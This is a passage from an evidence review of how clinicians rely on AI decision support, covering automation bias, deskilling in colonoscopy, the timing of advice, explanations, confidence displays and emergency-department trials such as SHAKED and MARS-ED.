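If inexperienced users follow wrong advice too readily, hospitals might try teaching them about AI. *Automation bias in large language model-assisted diagnostic reasoning among physicians trained in AI literacy* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, tested 44 physicians who had already completed a 20-hour course on AI. Both groups could consult an LLM's suggestions on six written cases, but for one group the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately.

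The course did not fully protect the physicians in this trial from being misled. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained comparison group. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly, or much worse.

A course on AI may also miss part of the problem. In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube et al., 2021), incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the source. A physician who defers to any confident adviser needs to know more about the disease or have a way to check the answer. Knowing how language models fail will help only if the physician can recognise a failure in the case at hand.

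### Loss of skill

Expertise protects clinicians only as long as they keep it, and using AI might erode it. The main evidence for this comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It compared the rate in the three months before the software arrived with the rate in the three months after, counting only colonoscopies done without AI.

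The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). An association remained after statistical adjustment, but the researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI. Sánchez points out that the patient mix or the season could also have changed between the two periods, or that a longer trend could have been under way.

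Even if the software caused the drop, the endoscopists may have kept their skills but grown used to its prompts and searched less carefully without them. A doctor who has become less careful might recover within days of being reminded, while one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining.

Life.hu, a Hungarian news site, reports that a 2026 Norwegian study followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in their unaided performance. This appears to be the trial published as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists with different levels of experience*, which counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. If so, it would have missed a decline confined to polyps under 5 mm. Small growths matter because, in a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, the gain from AI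 was concentrated in adenomas under 10 mm, including many of 5 mm or less.

The Norwegian result makes a large, universal loss of skill less likely but does not refute the Polish one. Thirteen physicians are too few to represent endoscopists in general, and an average can stay level while some improve and others get worse. Learning from the software's prompts could also offset a loss of vigilance. To establish whether AI use causes a loss of skill, researchers would have to randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI long enough to form habits, then test both groups without it. A second unaided test months later would show whether any loss lasted.

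### Who needs support and who needs protection

Users who are new to a task gain most from a system that is clearly more accurate than they are, but they are also the least able to notice when it is wrong. An on-screen reminder to "use clinical judgement" offers little protection because it relies on the ability they lack. They need a check that doesn't depend on their own skill at the task. For example, a general practitioner alone on a night shift may be unable to tell whether a box on an X-ray marks a real pneumothorax, but she can order a CT if the patient is stable. Where no such test exists, the software could refer cases where it and the user disagree, and any decision that would be dangerous if wrong, to someone with expertise in the task.

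Experts benefit most from help with what they might overlook, so marks on an image will often be more useful to them than a verdict. When an expert is already confident, advice may do harm. Jackson and colleagues cite a study of skin cancer diagnosis that concluded that confident experts should ignore AI support or not use it. Experts still need protection against missing findings that the AI didn't mark and, possibly, against losing skill. Sánchez proposes that units regularly audit how well clinicians perform without AI, though nobody yet knows how often audits are needed or how large a decline should cause concern.

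Specialists and non-specialists can share the same model and display of evidence, but sharing default settings is harder. A non-specialist may need a recommendation and a way to get a second opinion, whereas the same recommendation could distract a specialist or lead them to abandon a correct answer. The default should depend on the task rather than the user's job title, so a senior cardiologist who opens a chest X-ray should get the version for non-radiologists. A login may not be enough to choose the right version, because it usually records a person's post but not how well they read X-rays.

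None of the experiments above compared an interface adapted to expertise with a single interface for everyone. Before building two versions, a hospital could give each group of users the same cases with known answers, first without the AI and then with it, including some the AI gets wrong. If the groups respond alike, one version is enough. If they differ and the software cannot tell them apart, the version for non-specialists is the safer default wherever its extra check is quick, because the check takes specialists only a few seconds and may prevent a non-specialist from making a wrong diagnosis.

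## What order, explanations and stated confidence do to reliance

Without changing the model, designers of a decision support system can choose whether advice appears before or after the clinician has formed an opinion, what reasons come with it, how the system expresses confidence and what she can ask it. Ideally, a design change raises w, her accuracy when the advice is wrong, without lowering c, her accuracy when it is right. To do that, it has to help her tell good advice from bad. Many changes only make her more or less willing to accept advice in general, which tends to raise one figure and lower the other.

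### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may consider a diagnosis she would otherwise have missed, but she may also anchor on that answer, adjusting too little from it. If she commits to her own answer first, she can compare it with the AI's, but she spends longer on the case and may keep her answer even when the AI's is better.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. They worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using conventional resources such as PubMed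 and Google, then gave the AI those answers and decided whether to revise them.

The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, which is not a significant difference (95% confidence interval for the gap −1.7 to 7.6 points, p = 0.22). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer closest to a real decision, but this was one of several secondary comparisons.

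The trial also gives a score of 75% for conventional resources, which comes from the AI-second group's first answers rather than from a third group. Their seven-point gain may therefore include some benefit from looking at each case again. After seeing the AI's analysis, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

Seeing the AI's answer first probably did little harm in this trial because the AI was good at these cases. It averaged 87% on its own, so a physician who stayed close to its answer did well. Anchoring does the most damage when the first answer is wrong, and the researchers planted no errors. Everett and colleagues cite radiology research that found an anchoring effect when radiologists saw AI results before making their own assessment.

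The AI also anchored on the physicians' diagnoses. It was instructed to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but in the AI-second group it received both together. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of a physician's own diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. If the physician is wrong, a second opinion that repeats her diagnoses is of little help. Designers can avoid this by running the model before it receives the clinician's answer and showing the result only after she has answered.

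Answering first added 57 seconds to an average of about ten and a half minutes per case, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds (p = 0.016). An outpatient clinic could often spare the extra time, but a trauma team might not be able to.

Both groups did much better than the physicians in the earlier trial with the same cases, who gained almost nothing from GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit the structured comparison of the two analyses. That may be right, but practice with generative AI could explain part of the difference, since 32% of the earlier participants had never used it before, compared with 8% in this trial.

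### Cognitive forcing

Making the clinician record a provisional answer is one form of cognitive forcing, a design step that makes users think before accepting advice rather than accept it out of habit. Other forms delay the advice, show it only on request or require a reason for accepting it. But none indicates whether the advice is right. A clinician who has just written down her own diagnosis has more reason to defend it, and will sometimes do so even when the advice is correct.

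Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs. A forcing step improves overall accuracy only when:

(1 − p) × rise in w > p × fall in c

The doctor in the earlier example is right 90% of the time when the advice is correct (c) and 45% of the time when it is wrong (w). Suppose a forcing step changes these figures to 86% and 55%. If the AI is right in 60% of cases, the step raises her accuracy from 72% to 73.6%. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, the step lowers her accuracy from 81% to 79.8% and also takes up her time. The gain and the loss cancel out at an AI accuracy of about 71%. With an AI that is right in 95% of cases, w would have to rise by more than 19 points for every point that c fell for the step to be worthwhile, unless the errors it prevented were far more harmful than those it introduced.

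A very accurate system should therefore not force clinicians to deliberate over every case. It could reserve this for cases where a mistake would be grave or where it has performed poorly on similar patients.

Recording an answer first is also weaker protection against wrong advice than it may seem. In Hedman and colleagues' eardrum study, participants diagnosed every image before they saw any advice, and still abandoned many correct answers when the advice was wrong.

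The form of the step may matter more than the delay it imposes. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with an LLM. Seven used it as they liked, mostly to look up facts or confirm what they already thought. The other five had to write a note to a specialist and use it as their prompt, and they engaged more deeply with the response. Writing a referral note makes a clinician organize the case, and it takes no extra time when she needs a referral anyway. However, the study examined how clinicians worked and what they thought of the tools, so it is unknown whether the notes led to better decisions.

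### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation can show which parts of the input influenced the result, how a different input would have changed it, or which earlier patients resemble this one. It can also be an argument in prose. The table gives an example of each type for an invented case in which an AI recommends admitting a patient with pneumonia.

| Kind of explanation | What the clinician sees | What she can check | How it can mislead her |
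|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | A shaded patch on the X-ray, or a ranked list headed by low oxygen and age | Whether the findings are real | Real findings may not justify the conclusion |
| Counterfactual | "With an oxygen saturation of 96%, the recommendation would have been home care" | Whether the cut-off makes clinical sense | She may think that giving oxygen would remove the risk |
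| Similar cases | X-rays and outcomes of three earlier patients | Whether they resemble her patient in the ways that matter | Other similar patients may have done well at home |
| Written rationale | A paragraph that argues for admission | Each stated fact, against the record | Fluent prose can lead from true facts to a wrong conclusion |

Highlighted features are quick to read but do the least to help a physician judge the conclusion. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) argue that highlighted regions and feature-contribution scores do not let a physician verify a prediction, and they propose a retrieval-based explanation instead. Radiologists are trained to judge whether two images show the same thing, so they can compare the current image with earlier cases whose diagnoses are known.

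Many explanations come from a second program that approximates the model, so they may not show how the model reached its answer. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes three models that classified brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease, each with an accuracy above 82%. The same explanation method highlighted partly different brain regions for each model. A neurologist who found one of these highlighted scans convincing would have learned little about whether the classification was right.

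### Why a plausible explanation can mislead

Even when an AI's advice is wrong, the statements in its explanation are usually true. Suppose an AI wrongly recommends sending a patient home and lists her age, normal white cell count and healthy heart as the reasons. The doctor can confirm all three within seconds and may then feel that the recommendation has been checked. But if the model has no field for confusion, nothing on the list will remind the doctor that the patient has become confused since this morning.

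In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians in Pavia each reviewed ten real COVID-19 cases in which a model had predicted either hospital admission or home care. Each case came with three explanations: a ranked list of influential features, a small decision tree and a diagram of probabilities. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half were wrong and they knew that some would be. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

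That is weak evidence against explanations, partly because only ten clinicians took part. No one saw the predictions without explanations, so agreement might have been just as high without them. The five correct predictions always came first, which could have built trust before the errors began. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. The wrong predictions also seem to have involved borderline patients, so a clinician could reasonably disagree with the hospital about some of them.

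The study does show how much time explanations take. Two of the clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and each spent an average of 17 seconds on the ranked list, 20 to 30 on the probability diagram and more than 30 on the decision tree. One of them also spent longer looking at the patient's data when the prediction was wrong, but both still agreed with 90% of the predictions overall.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. When the AI was wrong, rationales written by an LLM misled lay people, while experienced physicians were less easily misled. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu concludes that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

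Explanations can also improve results without making users better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw explanations, separate advice based on each type of data, or both. The share of trials in which participants accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice was 61.8% with the overall advice alone and 66.9% with both additions. Those who saw both accepted more of the right advice, but there was no detectable change in how often they rejected wrong advice. Across all the displays, participants rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they would have done better overall if they had followed the AI every time.

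Studies of explanations seem to conflict partly because the effect of an explanation depends on how much people already rely on the system. If they are ignoring a good system, anything that makes them more willing to accept its advice will improve their decisions, but the same explanation may do harm where they already accept too much. Marks on chest X-rays helped non-radiologists in an experiment where all the advice was correct, so it is unclear how they would respond to misplaced marks. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that most studies of explanations with clinicians had fewer than 25 participants. Explanations tended to raise trust and confidence, and often mental effort, but more trust is desirable only if users trusted the system too little before.

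### Explanations and initial trust

Clinicians may need explanations most when a system is new to them. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about alerts that predict deterioration. They conclude that explanations are critical for initial trust and become less important as clinicians learn from experience whether the system is useful. Interviewees also valued explanations in complex or unfamiliar situations, and some thought junior staff needed them more.

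The interviews recorded clinicians' opinions and did not measure their decisions. The interviewees had used simpler rule-based tools or paper charts, so the claim that explanations matter less over time is largely a prediction. They also did not mind when two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate, but every alert in the exercise was accurate. On a ward, they would not know in advance whether an alert was accurate, and a strange reason might be the only sign that it was false.

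An unexplained alert can fail to change what people do. Hildt describes software in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. In tests on recorded calls, it detected more arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those without them. They could not see why the software had raised an alert. An explanation, such as the caller's words about gasping breaths, might have persuaded them to act, though nobody has tested this. Poor training and frequent false alerts are equally plausible reasons for the trial's result.

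If Rahman and colleagues are right, a hospital could show a system's explanations in full during its first months of use and later show them only when a user clicks. It should not then rely on the explanations to help users catch errors, because experienced users will have stopped reading them.

### Confidence and local reliability

A system can show its overall accuracy, its confidence in the current recommendation, or its record on similar past cases. Overall accuracy helps a clinician decide how much to trust the system in general, but the figure is the same for every patient, so she cannot use it to decide which recommendations to reject.

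A confidence score varies from case to case, but it comes from the model itself and may be wrong. A score is well calibrated if answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) notes that many machine learning models, especially deep learning models, are not well calibrated. A local reliability figure, by contrast, is based on how often the system was right on earlier cases like the current one.

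*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends that designers of clinical systems show users how the AI performed on similar past cases. It reports a study of 272 people in which this information improved decisions, but stating the AI's overall accuracy did not. The benefit was greatest when the AI was wrong but confident.

None of this was tested on a medical task. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which US adults recruited online guessed whether other people earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers chose the task partly because it needs no expertise. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's predictions, which were right 80% of the time. The other groups saw the predictions along with the AI's overall accuracy, a confidence score for each prediction, or both its overall accuracy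 and its accuracy for similar individuals.

The two papers' findings seem to conflict on whether showing the AI's overall accuracy helps. The 2025 paper reports that any level of information about the AI's performance improved results compared with no feedback, while the 2026 article reports no benefit from the overall figure. The papers may use different comparison groups, since one group had no AI and another had the AI without any performance figure.

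The result for confident errors is also puzzling. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 test cases, and in four of those its confidence was misleadingly high. Behzad and colleagues selected the cases so that whenever the confidence score was above 80%, the local figure was too. The local figure therefore gave no warning of those four errors. It may have been less extreme than the confidence score, or may have made participants more critical in general, but four cases are too few to support a design rule.

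Clinicians might benefit less than these participants did, because they have their own knowledge to weigh against the advice and rarely learn immediately whether they were right. The participants found out after every decision, including those in ten practice rounds. Gurney and colleagues suspect that people learn when to trust a system through exposure rather than explanation, since the participants' decisions improved but they didn't feel they understood the AI any better. If so, local figures should work best where clinicians see outcomes quickly.

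The idea is still worth testing in clinics because a local accuracy figure is quick to read and helps clinicians decide whether to trust the advice for this patient. The figure should appear with the number of cases behind it. A system that was right in 9 of 10 similar cases might have a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, while for 180 of 200 the range is 85% to 94%. For a rare disease there may be too few cases for a useful figure, and the display should make that clear. Clinicians may also prefer counts to percentages, since those whom Rahdari and colleagues studied disliked probabilistic language.

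### Letting clinicians question the system

Designers can let clinicians investigate a prediction for themselves instead of choosing one explanation for everyone. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a system that takes this approach to predicting risk from a patient's successive visits. It charts how the risk has changed over time and lists the factors that contributed most. Clinicians can click on a factor to see its history. AICare also compares the patient's values with those of similar patients and includes a recommendation written by an LLM.

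Sixteen clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics worked on cases with and without AICare. With it, they reported less mental effort (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018), but their accuracy was about the same. The added confidence would be an improvement if they had been too hesitant before, but it could also make them less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Junior clinicians used the system to structure their analysis and interacted with it less. Senior clinicians opened more of the underlying data and looked for flaws in the AI's reasoning, which may be why they took slightly longer. A single display could serve both groups because it showed the detail only when someone asked for it. That suits experts, who know what to look for, but a junior clinician who uses the list of factors to organise her thinking may overlook anything not on it.

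Nephrology and obstetrics could use the same AICare layout, but it had to show different information. Nephrologists used the system to follow patients with end-stage kidney disease over long periods, whereas obstetricians used it to assess the risk of preterm birth. Senior clinicians from both fields had helped to develop it over six years, and early interviews led the designers to drop the idea of a single risk score because it left out how the illness had developed. Comparisons with other patients also have to be specific to the specialty. A creatinine level that would be alarming in most people is ordinary in end-stage kidney disease. Creatinine usually falls in pregnancy, so a level that looks normal can be a warning sign.

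Clinicians in different specialties may also prefer different forms of explanation. In the Pavia study, infectious disease specialists preferred the ranked list of features in 72% of their ratings. Emergency physicians preferred the list in 44% of theirs and the decision tree in 36%, and one of them remarked that the tree resembled the flowcharts he already used in his head. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the tree may encourage more critical thinking because it takes more effort to read. They could not test this because the clinicians judged each prediction only after seeing all three explanations.

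## Emergency care: decisions in minutes with incomplete data

Emergency staff make several decisions about each patient, usually with more information each time. A hypothetical 71-year-old man, for example, arrives with sudden pain in his left side. At triage, the sorting of new arrivals by urgency, a nurse has a few minutes to decide how soon he needs a doctor, based on little more than his complaint, pulse and blood pressure. The doctor who sees him next recognises the familiar pattern of a kidney stone and orders pain relief and a urine test. As results come back, she weighs that diagnosis against the alternatives, including a leak from the aorta, the body's main artery, which can cause the same pain and kill him within hours. The last decision, known as disposition, is whether he goes home, to a ward or to an operating theatre.

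In *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*, Born, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) describe emergency decision-making as a move from heuristic to analytical reasoning. Doctors begin with pattern recognition and memorised checklists, which let them deal with threats to life and form a first idea of what is wrong. Later they work through possible diagnoses and treatments, revising them as they go. Pattern recognition is fast and needs little data, but it often produces an answer before most of the evidence has arrived. Decision support can help doctors correct that early answer, or it can make them less likely to revise it.

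### Why first impressions stick

If a triage nurse types "kidney stone?" into a patient's record, everyone who treats the patient afterwards starts with that diagnosis in mind. A diagnosis suggested by software could have the same effect, and time pressure probably strengthens it.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence from three experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction of students' performance before asking for their own. Participants with more time were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. Cao and colleagues had people answer spatial reasoning and counting problems before showing them the AI's recommendation. Those with more time were more likely to give up their own answer for the AI's. A short deadline can therefore encourage people to rely too much on an AI when they see its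 answer first, and too little when they answer first.

Having clinicians commit to an answer before they see advice may be riskier under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues compared showing advice before and after people gave their own answer in a medication selection task. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first answered faster than those in the other arrangements, with similar accuracy.

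None of these participants were clinicians or other experts in the task. Emergency doctors train to decide quickly and can check the advice against their own knowledge, so the size of the effect could be quite different for them. But they are still susceptible to it. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a catalogue of 30 kinds of failed mental shortcut in emergency medicine, including the habit of looking for evidence that supports a diagnosis but not for evidence against it.

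### Alerts before and after a working diagnosis

Born and colleagues reviewed 83 studies that compared care supported by an information system with usual emergency care. They sorted the systems by whether the information arrived before or after the doctor had a working diagnosis, and by whether it was active or passive. The table shows how many studies in the main groups found a positive effect.

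| When and for what | Active support | Passive support |
|---|---|---|
| Before a working diagnosis: detecting a condition and recommending measures | 6 of 18 | 8 of 9 |
| Afterwards: deciding whether a scan is necessary | 16 of 17 | 0 of 2 |
| Afterwards: changing a drug or dose | 11 of 11 | Mixed results in 3 studies |

Born and colleagues attribute the pattern to information overload. Early in the visit, doctors are taking in so much that they do not respond to alerts, though they will look something up when they are unsure. Later, there is less new information and less doubt about the diagnosis, so they can attend to a prompt. The 16 systems available throughout the visit fit this explanation. All were passive and made information easier to extract, for example by giving access to records from earlier care or presenting data graphically, and their results were consistently good.

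The rows differ in the size of the request as well as in timing. Among the early alerts, the three that improved adherence to guidelines each called for a single action: a lactate test, a blood culture or a report to child services. The five that failed to improve it each proposed several measures at once, and one of them called for multiple tests, scans and consultations. The later prompts were narrow almost by definition, since each was meant to make a doctor reconsider one scan or drug she was ordering. Doctors may respond better to small requests at any stage.

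The studies also measured different things. Seven of the 12 unsuccessful early alerts came from studies of deaths, admissions or length of stay, which depend on much besides one alert. In studies of what staff did, such as following a guideline or starting treatment sooner, 6 of 11 early alerts worked, compared with 7 of 8 passive tools. With so few studies, chance could explain that gap. Several of the later imaging prompts counted as successful because doctors ordered fewer scans, which an alert can achieve directly but which is good for patients only if the skipped scans would have been normal.

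The strong results for early passive support call for similar caution, because a doctor who is sure the man has a kidney stone will not look up the guideline on aortic aneurysms, however good it is.

To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to give doctors the same one-line prompt at two points in the visit and measure the same outcome. Until then, the review is better evidence for narrow prompts attached to an order than for a rule that alerts never work early in the visit. The review also excluded systems that act before the doctor's assessment, so it doesn't cover triage. Its search ended in April 2023, too early to include most work on LLMs.

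### Information or recommendations in the trauma room

Mastrianni and colleagues designed and tested a decision-support display for treating seriously injured children, where a team leader has to decide within minutes whether the child needs a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Of the 19 physicians they surveyed about what it should show, 17 wanted the recommended treatments and only 3 wanted details of the model's performance. A risk category alone didn't satisfy one doctor they interviewed, who responded to "medium risk" by asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

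The experiment involved 35 providers from six US health systems. Most were surgeons or emergency physicians, and nearly half of the 35 were surgical residents. Each worked online through 12 cases based on real patients, which the researchers chose because the right decision was unclear. For each case, an audio recording of about 90 seconds gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants could answer until 30 seconds after the recording ended.

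Participants had no AI support in three cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as the recorded voice reported them, and it marked abnormal values. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each treatment after the recording finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made 3 of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | p |
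|---|---|---|---|
| Information with recommendations, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information with recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

These figures come from 816 decisions by 34 of the participants. The share of correct answers rose from about 56% without support to about 65% with AI information and recommendations. Information alone did not produce a detectable improvement, but the two AI displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the trial does not establish that the recommendations helped. Neither display slowed people down.

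The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt. Participants gave about half of their first answers after the ambulance report and vital signs but before the examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions where a recommendation was due, the participant had finished the case before the recommendation appeared. Of the answers participants settled on while the recording was still playing, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone, although the two displays were identical up to that point.

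Part of that gap is an artefact, because anyone who corrected an early mistake after seeing a recommendation moved into the later group. But only about 16 answers changed this way, and adding them back lowers the 64% to roughly 61%. The rest may come from chance or from differences between the cases, but a recommendation cannot have improved an answer given before it appeared.

Recommendations shown after the doctors had chosen an answer seldom changed their minds. When the doctors had chosen wrongly and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched to the right answer in 15 of 66 decisions. When they had chosen correctly and then saw a wrong recommendation, they abandoned the right answer in 2 of 31. Showing recommendations late therefore limited the harm from wrong ones but also lost most of the benefit of correct ones. One would expect this from the lay experiments, and the doctors'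 expertise may have added to the effect.

Eighteen participants considered the recommendations, and 12 ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation, even a wrong one, as a reason to stop and think, while a surgeon found disagreement "discomfiting". Some worried that overriding a recommendation would make colleagues trust them less or expose them to legal action. A surgical resident thought junior doctors would find it harder to override one. An online experiment with no team in the room could not measure that pressure.

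### Accurate systems that changed little

Most research on emergency AI does not show what happens to real patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found live or prospective evaluations in only 8 of the 20 studies it could assess on this point. Successful adoption was more consistently associated with workflow fit, health record integration and clinician involvement than with the algorithm's accuracy. In two recent evaluations, accurate systems made almost no difference.

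SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs, runs in the emergency departments of Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa. It reads patients' histories and test results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and answers questions about the record. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports the results of a four-week evaluation, published in *Nature Medicine*, that covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units. Only one unit had the system.

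Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Yet patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units (p = 0.99). Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter where doctors had SHAKED, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, though they were more likely to use it for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98).

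The hospital had made much larger claims. According to Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), the developers said six months of use had cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), a statement from the hospital's American supporters, repeats the claims without the figures.

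The claims and the evaluation could both be true if they covered different periods or different parts of the visit. For instance, a faster decision to admit will not shorten the stay of a patient who then waits for a bed. But if a third of patients were admitted and each left the department an hour sooner, the average stay would fall by 20 minutes, and there was no sign of that in the evaluation. Both accounts of the claims omit what the developers compared their figures with. The evaluation had a parallel unit for comparison, so it deserves more weight, even though it was short and many staff had stopped using the system by the end.

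The developers also describe three patients whom SHAKED helped. The team was preparing the stroke protocol for a young woman with a paralysed face when the system flagged a complex dental procedure from two weeks earlier, and a specialist diagnosed an infection. For a baby with a broken thigh, it retrieved the record of an earlier visit for another injury, which made the staff suspect abuse. For a boy with muscle pain, it flagged blood results that suggested dangerously low potassium.

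Three successes without a count of false alarms are weak evidence of how often the system helps. They do show how it can help, because in each case the useful part was a fact that the hospital already held and that someone in a hurry might have missed. The stroke case also shows the risk. If the woman had been having a stroke, a persuasive suggestion about her teeth could have delayed the scan. The system should display the dental history without holding up the stroke protocol.

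The MARS-ED trial, at a Dutch university hospital, tested a score that predicts whether an emergency patient will die within 31 days. The score uses age, sex and at least four routine blood tests from the first two hours. Physicians first completed their assessment and answered questions about how ill they thought the patient was (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*). For patients in the intervention group, a researcher then showed them the score beside the average risk for people of the same age and sex, and asked whether they wanted to change the treatment plan.

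They did so for 1 of 644 patients, according to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026). Admissions, intensive care use and length of stay were similar with and without the score, even though it predicted death better than the physicians did. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the score ranked the one who died as higher risk 84% of the time, compared with 73% to 76% for the physicians' own impressions. The score also often differed from what they expected. It was higher in 27% of cases and lower in 25%.

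The late timing probably mattered, as it did in the trauma experiment, but in that experiment doctors corrected about a quarter of their early mistakes after seeing a correct recommendation. The difference may be that the trauma display named a treatment. Doctors cannot tell what to do from a high risk of death within a month alone. An old man with advanced cancer may have a very high score and already be receiving the right care. Almost all emergency patients in the Netherlands come by referral, and 62.5% of those in the trial were admitted, so for many of them admission, the obvious response to a high score, was already planned. The trial shows that the score was of almost no use when presented after physicians had made their plan. It did not test showing the score earlier or tying it to a specific action.

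### Hours on shift

The SHAKED evaluation also provides the best evidence here on fatigue, though it is indirect. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). If the decline were steady, a doctor who opened it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about one in five after four hours and one in fifteen after eight.

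Yesil, a physician who runs a health AI company, attributes the decline in use to fatigue. That is plausible for the decline within a shift, but the evaluation, as he reports it, measured hours and not tiredness. Use may also fall because departments are more crowded later in a shift, or because doctors near the end of one are finishing with patients they already know and don't need a summary. Hours on shift can't easily explain the fall from 68% to 30% over four weeks, unless shifts became longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that the answers, though appropriate, seldom changed what they did.

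People are also less likely to catch a system's errors near the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, so a tired doctor may ignore a passive tool but accept an active one too readily. No study of emergency doctors described here measured both effects. A study could do so by recording how busy the department is and how long each doctor has been awake, then testing in simulation how often tired and rested doctors accept planted errors.

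Whether the cause is fatigue or crowding makes little difference to the design. If clinicians have to open a safety check themselves, they will be least likely to use it late in the shift. The check should appear automatically in the few situations where an omission would be dangerous, and ordinary suggestions can stay hidden until a clinician clicks to see them.

### Triage

A triage nurse has to decide who goes first and rarely has time to open a second program, so the software should automatically show its suggestion in the form where she records the urgency category. It should suggest a category, not a diagnosis. In Boston, o1 produced better lists of diagnoses from triage records than two physicians did, but later staff may fail to question a single diagnosis attached to a patient at the door. The message "See within ten minutes: low blood pressure for his age, sudden pain" would get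 the man with the aortic leak to a doctor quickly without wrongly suggesting a kidney stone.

The nurse can choose a triage category first, which takes no extra time because she already does this. The software then needs to alert her only when its category differs from hers. There is a good argument for letting it propose only a higher urgency, because a patient it wrongly moves down the queue may deteriorate unseen in the waiting room.

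Moving some patients up the queue also makes others wait longer. Suppose that 1,000 patients arrive, 50 of them critically ill, and the nurses recognise 40 of those. Software that finds 8 of the other 10 might also move up 72 patients who could have waited. If the department can see only 30 extra patients promptly, it needs a higher threshold for moving patients up, even if the software then finds only 5 of the 10. The right threshold depends on staffing as well as on the model, so a hospital should not simply adopt one that worked elsewhere. Recalculating urgency while patients wait may help more than setting a very sensitive threshold on arrival, because new measurements can show who is getting worse.

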